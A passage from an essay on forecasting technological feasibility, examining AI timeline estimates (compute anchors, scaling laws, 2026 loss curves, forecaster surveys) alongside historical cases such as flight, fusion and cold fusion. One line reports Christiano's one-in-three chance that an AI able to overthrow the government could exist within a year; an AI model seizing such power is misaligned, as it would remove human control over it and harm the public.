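Landgrebe and Smith also reject the evidence from benchmarks, the standard tests on which AI models keep improving. Their best example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from real software projects. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after auditing 138 problems that a strong model could not solve reliably and finding serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Leading models at first scored about 23 per cent on a newer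 test with less public material, while similar models scored more than 70 per cent on the old one, though the new tasks were also longer and harder.

These faults can make a model look better than it is, as when it has memorized a solution, or worse, as when the test rejects correct answers. Landgrebe and Smith accept that a bad test cannot show that an ability is absent, and that the audits are not evidence for their thesis that machine intelligence cannot be built.

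Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail on sequences of tokens absent from their training material. They dated their paper 9 October 2026, six weeks before Alpöge released the Riemann proof. Nobody had found a proof before then, so none could have been in the training data, and a leaked answer cannot explain the result. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics has fixed rules, whereas a conversation or a street does not. This would protect their main thesis, but they made no exception for mathematics in their prediction.

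### The brain as an existence proof

Anyone who argues that a physical mechanism cannot be intelligent has to explain why the brain can be. Brains find long proofs, learn human behaviour partly from examples, and finish long tasks despite making mistakes. Landgrebe and Smith describe their position as strict materialism, so they agree that the brain is physical. They also say that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, which is what they mean by intelligence. A changing world therefore does not prevent a physical system from being intelligent.

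A critic has to name something that brains have and computers cannot. Landgrebe and Smith argue that machine intelligence cannot be built because nobody can write down an adequate model of a mind. But evolution produced brains without a model, by keeping the variations that worked. Developers who train a neural network likewise choose its structure and a rule for adjusting it, but do not specify what it will learn. The evolution of the brain therefore counts against the assumption that a builder must first understand intelligence.

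The brain is less direct evidence that digital computers can be intelligent. It proves that some arrangement of matter can be intelligent, but to conclude that a program can be, we must also assume that a computer can do whatever in the brain matters for intelligence. Most of the known physics supports this assumption, and the recent mathematical results support it for one kind of thinking, but neither proves it for all kinds.

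The existence of the human brain does not show that today's training methods will be enough to build machine intelligence. A child starts with the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolution and learns with a body, among other people. Text and pictures may or may not be an adequate substitute for these. The brain also does not show how far a machine could exceed human ability, just as the largest bird did not show how large an aircraft could be.

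## Estimates of the computing power machine intelligence needs

The brain shows that a physical system can think, but not how much computing a machine would need to do the same. People have been trying to estimate that amount since 1950. Many forecasts of machine intelligence start from such an estimate, then use the rate at which computing is getting cheaper to predict when that much will be affordable.

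### Turing's billion digits

Alan Turing made an early estimate in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). The paper describes an imitation game in which a questioner exchanges typed messages and tries to tell a machine from a person. Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with storage for about 10^9 binary digits would play well enough that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes.

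Turing based his estimate of the storage a thinking machine would need on the brain. Estimates of the brain's storage ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 digits. Turing preferred the low end, and guessed that most of the space held visual memories and only a small part served for higher thinking. He thought computers were already fast enough, because their parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He expected the hard part to be writing the program. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at that rate for fifty years would write about 10^9 digits (60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50). He thought it might be quicker to build a machine like a child's mind and teach it.

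By 2000, an ordinary personal computer had about as much memory as Turing had predicted for that date, a billion binary digits or 125 megabytes, but no program of that year could meet his standard. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego ran five-minute tests with language models that they had told to adopt a particular personality. Questioners took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time and Meta's Llama 3.1 56 per cent, so both passed easily.

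Llama has 405 billion parameters, the numbers a neural network learns. At 16 binary digits each, they take up 6.5 × 10^12 digits, about 6,500 times Turing's figure. A smaller model might also have passed, so Turing's error may have been smaller. He was right that teaching a machine would be easier than writing out everything it had to know.

### Moravec's retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec, who had also designed the rotating orbital cable, estimated speed instead of storage. His 1998 version of the calculation went like this:

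1. The retina does some of the brain's best-understood work. It detects edges and movement at about a million points, roughly ten times a second.
2. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer doing the retina's job needs 10^9 instructions a second.
3. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the part of the retina that does this processing.
4. A computer doing the whole brain's job therefore needs about 10^14 instructions a second.

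In 1988, Moravec multiplied his estimate of the retina's computing power by 10,000 to get 10^13 calculations per second for the whole brain. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010. In 1998, he gave a higher estimate and expected cheap machines to reach it in the 2020s.

Both hardware forecasts came true. The fastest supercomputers passed 10^13 operations a second by 2002 and 10^14 in 2005, and by 2025 a graphics card that cost about $2,000 could do 10^14. But Moravec also expected the software to keep up with the hardware, and the supercomputers of 2005 were nowhere near intelligent.

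Moravec estimated the computing power needed to run a mind but left out the computation needed to teach it. Llama does about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, or 8 × 10^11 operations per token. At three tokens a second, roughly the speed of speech, it needs 2.4 × 10^12 operations a second, well within Moravec's figure. Training it took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which would have taken 12,000 years on a machine running at Moravec's estimated speed for the brain.

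### Cotra's biological anchors

In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how much it would cost to train a "transformative" model and when somebody could afford it. By "transformative" she meant that the model would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her colleague Joseph Carlsmith had estimated that 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second would probably be enough to match the brain, with 10^15 as a central figure. Cotra guessed that a machine would be somewhat less efficient than the brain and would need about 10^16.

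She did not know which biological quantity to compare the training with, so she used several. The lifetime anchor assumes that training a machine takes as much computation as a person's brain performs while they grow up. The evolution anchor assumes it takes as much as the nervous systems of all our ancestors and their contemporaries performed over about a billion years.

The neural-network anchors lie between these two. Each is the product of the machine's running speed, the number of training examples, and the length of each example. The length is the time a model must act before anyone can tell how well it did. This can be judged at once for a model that predicts the next word, but might take a year for one that runs a company. Cotra estimated the number of examples from how much more data networks need as they grow. The table uses a round figure of 10^14 examples to show the effect of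 their length.

| Anchor | Calculation | Operations needed for training |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^15 a second × 10^9 seconds | 10^24 |
| Neural network, one-second examples | 10^16 × 1 × 10^14 | 10^30 |
| Neural network, one-hour examples | 10^16 × 3,600 × 10^14 | 4 × 10^33 |
| Neural network, one-year examples | 10^16 × 3 × 10^7 × 10^14 | 3 × 10^37 |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with long examples | About 10^33 |
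| Evolution | 10^25 a second × 10^16 seconds | 10^41 |

The anchors span 17 orders of magnitude. Cotra gave 65 per cent of the weight to the neural-network anchors, 10 per cent each to the genome and evolution anchors, and 5 per cent to the human lifetime anchor. The remaining 10 per cent was for the possibility that all the anchors were too low.

To turn numbers of operations into dates, she assumed three trends. The price of computing would halve every two and a half years. Better algorithms would halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years. The most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and spending on the largest run would then double every two years until it reached 1 per cent of the American economy. The next table applies these trends, starting from about 10^17 operations per dollar in 2020 and assuming that algorithms halve the computing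 needed every three years.

| Year | Cost of the largest run | Operations it buys | Equivalent with 2020 algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^26 | 10^27 |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 2 × 10^29 | 7 × 10^30 |
| 2052 | $540 billion | 4 × 10^32 | 6 × 10^35 |

Cotra estimated an even chance of transformative AI by about 2050. The three trends together multiply the available computing power by ten every 2.7 years while spending is growing, and about every four years afterwards. An anchor that is wrong by a factor of a thousand therefore moves the date by only 8 to 13 years. The forecast depends as much on whether the trends continue as on the anchors.

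In August 2022 Cotra brought her median estimate forward to about 2040, with a 35 per cent chance by 2036 and 15 per cent by 2030. She was using a more specific and somewhat less demanding milestone, a model that could automate AI research. She also thought it more likely that training on short examples would be enough, and deep learning had kept improving with scale.

### Does the brain tell us anything?

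Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that brains and computers use computing power so differently that knowing how much one needs is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast machine intelligence for the year engineers learn to supply a computer with 20 watts. He also argued that the amount of computing power needed is not fixed, because it falls as people understand intelligence better. He noted that Cotra's date was thirty years away, as forecasts of AI had so often been.

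The joke about watts is not quite a fair comparison, because power is incidental to thinking, while computing is plausibly what thinking consists of. Yudkowsky's point about understanding is harder to answer. Le Conte treated the bird's weight as a limit on flying machines, although a machine could fly in a way that birds could not. An estimate based on the brain's computing power could mislead in the same way, and in either direction. Someone who knew an excellent algorithm would need far less computing than the brain uses, and someone who had only bad ones would need far more.

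Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors work best as a soft upper bound. Evolution produced intelligence by blind trial and error. If people had as much computing power as evolution used, they could copy that method, and any insight they had would only reduce the amount needed. On this view, the anchors make it hard to believe that machine intelligence will take centuries, though they do not show when it will arrive.

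These estimates are better used as soft upper bounds, which the true requirement could exceed. A strict upper bound needs a design that would work with the stated amount of computation, and nobody has one for the evolution anchor. Its 10^41 operations cover the animals' nerve cells but not their environment, which would also have to be simulated. Evolution may also have been lucky, because intelligent observers would find themselves on a planet where it succeeded even if success was very unlikely.

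### The training runs of 2026

The leading companies no longer publish how much computing they use. Outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, and xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, at about 5 × 10^26. Cotra's trends give 4 × 10^26 for the largest training run of 2025, so that part of her forecast was very accurate. For the largest runs of 2026, 10^27 is a reasonable guess, though it could be wrong by a factor of ten.

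The figure of 10^27 is a thousand times the lifetime anchor, a thousandth of the lowest neural-network figure in the table, and a hundred-trillionth of the evolution anchor. GPT-4 had already used twenty times the lifetime anchor without transforming the world, so matching a child's computing was not enough to do that with the algorithms of 2023.

But the anchors assume 2020 algorithms, and algorithms have improved much faster than Cotra expected. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power language models needed to reach a given performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, algorithms improve 512-fold in six years, which makes 10^27 operations in 2026 equivalent to about 5 × 10^29 in 2020. This is close to the anchor for one-second examples. However, Ho's margin of error ran from 5 to 14 months, so the improvement over six years could be anywhere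 from 35-fold to 20,000-fold.

There may be no single factor for converting the operations in a modern training run into their 2020 equivalent. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little or not at all in small training runs but a great deal in large ones. In his invented example, one method saves 10 per cent in a run of 10^20 operations but makes a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. The conversion factor then depends on the size of run used for the comparison.

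Models trained with roughly this much computing, far less than the genome or evolution anchors, have helped settle the Navier–Stokes problem. This is evidence for the low end of Cotra's range, at least for mathematics. The models have not yet changed the economy as the Industrial Revolution did, so her own question is still open.

### Predicting loss from computing

Scaling laws are a way to forecast AI without reference to the brain. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

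Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that loss falls smoothly as models get bigger. In their plots, which the podcast CoRecursive reproduces, it follows a power law in computing, in data and in the number of parameters. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a later version in 2022. For a model with N parameters that has trained on D tokens,

loss = 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

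The 1.69 is the part that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. If a developer uses 20 tokens for each parameter, close to the best balance that Hoffmann found, the formula gives these losses:

| Operations | Parameters | Loss | Excess over 1.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 9 billion | 2.15 | 0.46 |
| 10^24 | 91 billion | 1.92 | 0.23 |
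| 10^26 | 910 billion | 1.80 | 0.11 |
| 10^28 | 9 trillion | 1.75 | 0.06 |

A hundred times as much computing halves the excess loss. A company can therefore train a few small models and predict the loss of a much larger one before paying to train it. This doesn't require a full theory of why the method works, and neither did the formula that fusion engineers fitted to data from their tokamaks.

The formula predicts a loss of 1.80 for a run of 10^26 operations, but it doesn't predict whether a model with that loss can write a working program or prove a theorem. People have learned which abilities come with which loss by training models and testing them.

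In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that loss is still the best single measure of progress, and publishes the company's figures for loss on part of its own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main ones as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that the models gave to the right token rose from 37 per cent to 40 and then 47. Because these probabilities multiply from token to token, a model at 0.76 would give the correct text of 100 tokens of code about three million times the probability that GPT-4 does.

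Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68. He bases this range only on the earlier pattern, not on a theory. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that when Pachocki published the figures, Yudkowsky remarked that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

### A break in the curve

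Cotra, who now works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, helped to analyse OpenAI's data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the lines, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten.

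Under a scaling law, the curve should flatten, because each step takes a hundred times as much computing as the last. To make it steeper, OpenAI must have found much better methods or data, increased its computing very fast, or both. The new slope matters a great deal if we take Pachocki's window seriously, because getting from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about three years at the old rate and less than six months at the new one.

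A more mundane explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the steep part of the curve reflects a backlog of improvements and will not last. Anthropic's curve fits this account fairly well. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change was less clear, partly because the loss had never stopped falling.

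The measurement may also be flawed. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits to having used only a small amount of test data. Ord also worries that recent models train on more code, which would inflate their scores on a test made of code. This second problem is probably minor, because Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured models on code, web pages and a mixture of other text and got much the same result with each.

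A more serious limitation is that loss covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for solving problems. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, made loss famous with a 2020 paper. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after the first stage, but does not think it is enough as a basis for safety limits.

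OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, meaning they predicted text about equally well, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their scores on a general index of capability as 127 and 149. The best models have been gaining about 16.6 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. If Lorica's scores are on that index, o3 was more than a year of progress ahead of GPT-4o.

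Ivanov fitted the index scores of 19 reasoning models with public parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to their loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 per cent of the 13.3 points a year by which the best public models improved. A forecast that used loss alone would have missed about half the progress. The margin of error on the 52 per cent is wide, from 35 to 75 per cent, and the leading companies' private models may behave differently.

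Epoch AI found that progress on three of its four measures of capability sped up when reasoning models arrived, around the time developers began to use much more reinforcement learning. The fourth, which allows a model only five attempts at a programming task and no outside tools, showed no change. Neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's shows a break in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss.

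### Forecasts in late 2026

Some forecasters now judge how far they are from their goal by what AI systems already do. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) still estimates the computing power needed, adjusted for better algorithms, but without using the brain as a reference. Its target is an "Automated Coder", an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

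They first set the requirement from METR's time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks a model can finish. But nobody knows what length corresponds to an Automated Coder. They now prefer uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the company's engineers. They find how long (uplift − 1) takes to double and extrapolate. For example, if AI made the engineers twice as fast and (uplift − 1) doubled every six months, after eighteen months the engineers would work nine times as fast as they would without AI.

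These forecasts change quickly. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the three, gave an even chance of a "Superhuman AI Researcher" before 2029. This is roughly an AI that a company would rather have than a team of the best human researchers without any AI. By 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected it in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They changed their forecasts because METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times.

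The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed his mind. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) he gives the much shorter times in the table. Two weeks later he brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

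Erdil is far more cautious than Patel or Kokotajlo. METR's *Notes* (2026) list a forecast in between, which Thomas Kwa made in February with a model of only eight parameters.

| Forecaster | What is to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil | "Full automation" | Median 2040 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion gives AIs "more competent than any human expert" before 2029 | About 20% |
| Kokotajlo | The same | More than 50% |
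| Kwa | AI does 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues | A Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Patel | AIs "as good as the best humans at AI research" | A couple of years, possibly a couple of months |
| Patel | AIs "at least as good as the best human experts in every field" | By 2030 |

The forecasts differ partly because they answer different questions. An AI could be the world's best AI researcher and still be a poor lawyer, so Lifland's 2027 and Erdil's 2040 could in principle both be right. Patel's 2030 is ten years before Erdil's date, but physical work, which "full automation" could include, may explain some of that gap. Erdil and Kokotajlo did answer the same question, how likely an intelligence explosion is before 2029. Kokotajlo's probability is more than twice Erdil's, though they agreed that the difference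 was not huge.

Recent progress is evidence against the slower forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found nearly all of them too slow, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did better. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they promised in six months took six to eighteen. But 18 months is a short period, and someone who was wrong about it could be right about 2040.

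Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI research can speed itself up when the amount of computing power stays the same. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, and that doubling their efficiency lets a company run twice as many of them. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total amount of research ever done doubles. Successive doublings of efficiency then come faster if r is above 1 and slower if it is below 1. For example, each doubling takes about 70 per cent as long as the one before if r is 2, and twice as long if r is 0.5.

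Kokotajlo thinks the feedback will probably be strong. Erdil gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it will carry progress through many orders of magnitude in the next three years, because he sees too little evidence for a higher figure. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, is closer to Kokotajlo's view. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives a one-in-three chance that an AI able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down.

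Patel argues that the effect is strong because AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that machines are already good at. Developers want methods that work and care little for theory, so a system can try thousands of ideas and keep the ones that improve a model. But checking a proof takes little computing, while testing a new training method uses up more of a company's limited supply. If the best methods help only in large runs, as Davidson describes, each test needs more computing and r is lower. Davidson guesses that this effect is small, given how he thinks companies measure their progress, and has asked them to publish the data that would settle the question.

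## What the cases share and where they differ

The table gives one estimate from each of the main cases, with the number that mattered most to it.

| Case | What people knew | Decisive parameter | Estimate | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | Birds and gliders fly | Power per pound of engine | Newcomb, 1906: impossible with known materials and forces | The Wrights flew in 1903 | Too pessimistic |
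| Moon rocket | Newton's laws | Exhaust speed | Campbell, 1941: take-off weight two billion times the payload | About 600 times for Apollo 11 | Too pessimistic |
| Chain reaction | Uranium splits and has neutrons to spare | Neutrons released per neutron absorbed | Fermi, 1939: a 10% chance | Achieved in 1942 | Somewhat too pessimistic, if wrong at all |
| Critical mass | How neutrons spread and escape | Fission cross-section | Frisch and Peierls, 1940: 600 grams | 46 kilograms | Too optimistic |
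| Burning the air | How hot gas radiates | Nitrogen's fusion cross-section | LA-602, 1946: heat loss at least 1.6 times the gain | No bomb has ignited the air | Danger overstated on purpose |
| Fusion power | The Sun and the hydrogen bomb work | Confinement time | Bhabha, 1955: within two decades | No power station by 2026 | Too optimistic |
| Quantum computers | Quantum mechanics | Error rate relative to the threshold | Haroche and Raimond, 1996: error correction will fail after a few operations | It works, but no machine is yet large enough to factor useful numbers | Too pessimistic about correction |
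| Machine intelligence | Brains think | Computing needed for training | Cotra, 2020: an even chance by about 2050 | Undecided | Date probably too late |

Hardly any of these errors came from getting a law of nature wrong. The optimists were right that physics allowed the technology, but misjudged how much material or time it would take. The pessimists mostly calculated correctly, but for the wrong problem.

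### Where the calculations went wrong

The pessimists' most common mistake was calculating how hard one design would be to build and treating the result as if it applied to every design. Newcomb did this with an enlarged copy of a small flying machine, Clarke with a Moon ship that landed whole, and Landgrebe and Smith with a complete model of the mind. A claim that a technology can't be built is much stronger if the person making it can say which other designs it covers. Pearson's taper formula covers every cable that simply hangs from geostationary orbit, so it still rules out steel for any such cable.

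Other forecasters treated a guess as a measurement. Frisch and Peierls did so with their cross-section, and the Wrights at first trusted an inherited value for the pressure of air. How much such an error matters depends on how the number enters the formula. An error of a factor of 1.5 changes a wing's lift by the same factor and a critical mass by a factor of 3.4. The mass ratio a rocket needs for escape rises from 12 to 42 if the exhaust leaves at 3 km/s instead of 4.5. A quantum computer with an error rate of 0.9 per cent needs about 24 times as many physical qubits for each logical qubit as one with a rate of 0.6 per cent. Forecasters can calculate this sensitivity before measuring the number, and so learn which measurement to make first.

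Dean and Naibo, and van Rooij and colleagues, wrongly assumed that the problems people care about are as hard as the hardest problems of the same kind. LA-602 also used a worst case, but this was the right choice because its purpose was to rule out an accident.

In both cases the early theory left out a phenomenon, which checking the arithmetic would not have exposed. Turbulence made fusion far harder than the theory of collisions implied, while error correction made quantum computing far easier than the physics of a single qubit implied. Because the surprises went in opposite directions, a forecaster can't allow for them by adding a margin in one direction. There were hints of both, however, since Bohm had seen plasmas leak and error correction already worked for ordinary bits.

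### Clarke's two failures

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), Clarke divided mistaken judgments that a technology can't be built into failures of nerve and failures of imagination. In the first, the forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot accept the conclusion they support. In the second, he reasons correctly from the known facts but doesn't allow for a vital one that is still undiscovered.

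Clarke, in the chapter that Fabius Maximus reprints, uses the astronomer William Pickering as an example of a failure of nerve. A few years after the Wrights' first flights, Pickering pointed out that the power an aircraft needs grows as the cube of its speed. If 30 horsepower gave 40 miles per hour, 100 miles per hour would take 470 horsepower, so he saw no hope of competing with trains or cars for speed using existing devices. By the same rule, 440 miles per hour would take 40,000 horsepower. An Italian seaplane reached that speed in 1934 with about 3,000, mostly because its designers had removed so much drag. Pickering's cube law holds for a machine that keeps its shape, so his mistake looks more like assuming that the design would stay the same than like a failure of nerve.

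The philosopher Auguste Comte is a better example for Clarke's other category. Comte wrote in 1835 that we could never know what the stars are made of. He died in 1857, and within about three years Gustav Kirchhoff had identified metals in the Sun from the dark lines in its light. Yudkowsky gives a similar case in *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism*. Lord Kelvin carefully estimated that the Sun was around sixty million years old, but his figure was far too low because nobody then knew about nuclear reactions.

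Clarke also put Rutherford here, for not considering that a nuclear reaction might release more energy than it took to start. However, the lithium reaction in Rutherford's laboratory already did that whenever a proton hit a nucleus, but he lacked a reaction that supplied its own projectiles.

The categories describe errors well once we know the answer, but they help little beforehand, when nobody can tell whether a vital fact is missing. They also leave out the optimists. Clarke's First Law goes further and holds that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right to call something possible and very probably wrong to call it impossible. In physics, he joked, "elderly" means over thirty. Bethe, at 36, was an exception when he correctly judged that an atomic bomb could not ignite the air.

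Clarke's most sweeping claim was that people will achieve anything theoretically possible if they want it enough. No failure could refute this, because one can always say that people did not want it enough. The claim also ignores calculations of how hard a project would be, which can show that it is hopeless, as they do for a steel cable to orbit.

### Whether builders can tell how close they are

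Yudkowsky's explanation concerns what people can know shortly before a breakthrough. The title of his 2017 essay, *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, refers to an experiment published in 1968, in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reacted, compared with only 10 per cent of those who sat with two actors feigning indifference. Yudkowsky thinks that a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially safe to leave. He expects no event to make it socially safe to react to AGI, because people will be able to argue about every sign of its approach.

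He gives several reasons why even leading builders misjudge the distance:

- Someone who doesn't see how to do a thing feels much the same whether it is fifty years away or two. Wilbur Wright and Fermi are his examples.
- The people who know most set the pace, and a typical expert doesn't know what they know.
- Experts judge difficulty by their present tools. Yudkowsky reckoned in 2017 that one graduate could do in a week anything that the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier.

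He also suspected that most confident forecasts were not based on a model. At a conference he asked a panel of well-known researchers to name the least impressive feat they were sure nobody would manage within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said that no program would reach 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, short passages that test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to. Programs were then scoring between 50 and 60 per cent, and one reached about 70 within months. But none passed 80 until 2019, after the two years had ended, so the researcher had answered a short, definite question correctly.

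*Failures in technology forecasting*, a reply to Yudkowsky and to similar passages by Toby Ord, objects that the historical cases are less clear than they look. A forecast that gives an event a 10 per cent chance is not necessarily bad if the event happens, and Wright's fifty-year estimate was a private remark that he recalled long afterwards. Rutherford's speech provoked Szilard into proving him wrong, so the timing was less of a coincidence than it seems. A commenter answered that this only makes technology harder to predict, since Rutherford could hardly have foreseen the effect of his speech.

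Fermi's later work is a more direct test of Yudkowsky's account. Fifteen months before the Chicago pile ran, Fermi could judge how far he was from a self-sustaining chain reaction, because he had measured k, the multiplication factor, and knew the value it had to reach. Outsiders could not, because the work was secret. This supports Yudkowsky's point about the people who know most. Builders can also think they are closer to success than they are, as Harwell did with ZETA and the planners of NIF did when they expected ignition by 2012.

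Grace (2021) disputes the psychology, citing a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which an alarm also rang and the people sitting with actors stayed in their seats. Grace thinks concern about a danger normally grows gradually, as evidence accumulates and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early. The forecasters who shortened their AI timelines in 2026 after new measurements fit this account, although a few forecasters changing their minds is much less than the common knowledge Yudkowsky had in mind.

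### Doubters who were right

Flight, rockets and the chain reaction are famous partly because eminent people had dismissed them. If experts rejected 1,000 proposals and were right about 990, the other ten would be enough to fill a chapter like Clarke's, and its readers might conclude that experts are usually wrong. *Failures in technology forecasting* criticises Yudkowsky's examples on these grounds, arguing that someone looking for four such mistakes could probably find them whether experts were right 99 per cent of the time or 1 per cent.

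Daniel Kokotajlo replied in a comment that even hand-picked cases set a minimum for how often important technologies take people by surprise. If aircraft and nuclear weapons are two of the hundred most important technologies, at least 2 per cent of that hundred surprised almost everybody. This is a good reason not to ignore the famous cases, but the usual rate could be anything from 2 per cent up.

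Correct refusals are harder to find because people forget them, but cold fusion is well documented. On 23 March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had produced fusion at room temperature. They had passed a current through heavy water, in which deuterium replaces ordinary hydrogen, so that deuterium soaked into a palladium rod. They reported more heat than chemistry could explain. Physicists doubted it for these reasons:

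1. Two deuterium nuclei that fuse release about 3.7 MeV on average, and about half the time they emit a neutron. One watt of heat therefore takes 1.7 × 10^12 fusions a second and produces more than 8 × 10^11 neutrons.
2. Fleischmann and Pons reported about 40,000 neutrons a second, some 20 million times too few for one watt. The full number would have given anyone working beside the apparatus a lethal dose within hours.
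3. Deuterium nuclei sit further apart in palladium than in a molecule of deuterium gas. The physicists Steven Koonin and Michael Nauenberg calculated that the two nuclei in such a molecule fuse at a rate of about 3 × 10^-64 per second. To get one watt from 10^23 nuclei, the rate would have to be about 10^53 times higher.

Believers in cold fusion had to suppose both that palladium sped up fusion enormously and that it changed what fusion produces. Groups at Harwell, MIT and Caltech looked for the effect in 1989 and did not find it, and a Google-funded team reported the same result in 2019. Under Clarke's First Law, a distinguished but elderly scientist who says something is possible is almost certainly right. Fleischmann was 61 and a Fellow of the Royal Society, so the law would have favoured his claim, which these experiments did not support.

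The sceptics had not ruled out all fusion at room temperature. Muons, which are like electrons but about 200 times heavier, can pull two nuclei close enough to fuse at low temperatures, and physicists observed this in the 1950s. But making a muon takes more energy than the fusions it causes give back.

The hafnium weapon is a less familiar example. Hafnium-178 has an isomer, a long-lived excited state of the nucleus, that stores 2.45 MeV and has a half-life of 31 years. One gram of it holds about as much energy as 300 kilograms of TNT. In 1999 Carl Collins of the University of Texas at Dallas and colleagues reported that X-rays from a dental machine made the isomer release its energy slightly faster. The US Defense Department paid for research into a possible weapon.

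Nuclear physicists objected that the effect was far larger than the known interaction between X-rays and nuclei allows. A team from three American national laboratories repeated the test with a much more intense beam and saw no effect. Even a real effect would have been far from enough for a weapon, because X-rays in hafnium lose nearly all their energy to electrons, as Rutherford's protons did in lithium. An X-ray of 10,000 electronvolts that set off one nucleus would release 245 times its own energy, so at least one X-ray in 245 would have to set off a nucleus just to break even. A bomb would also need each release to set off others, and nobody had shown that this was possible. In 2008 a review at Livermore concluded that the scheme was impractical.

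Sceptics of cold fusion and the hafnium trigger compared each claim with existing measurements of reactions, and found a gap of many orders of magnitude that no rearrangement of the apparatus would close. Newcomb, by contrast, had compared the flying machine only with a design of his own. But the cold fusion and hafnium cases are imperfect controls for a forecast, because somebody already claimed to have seen the effect and other laboratories could check within months or a few years.

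### Scoring forecasts in bulk

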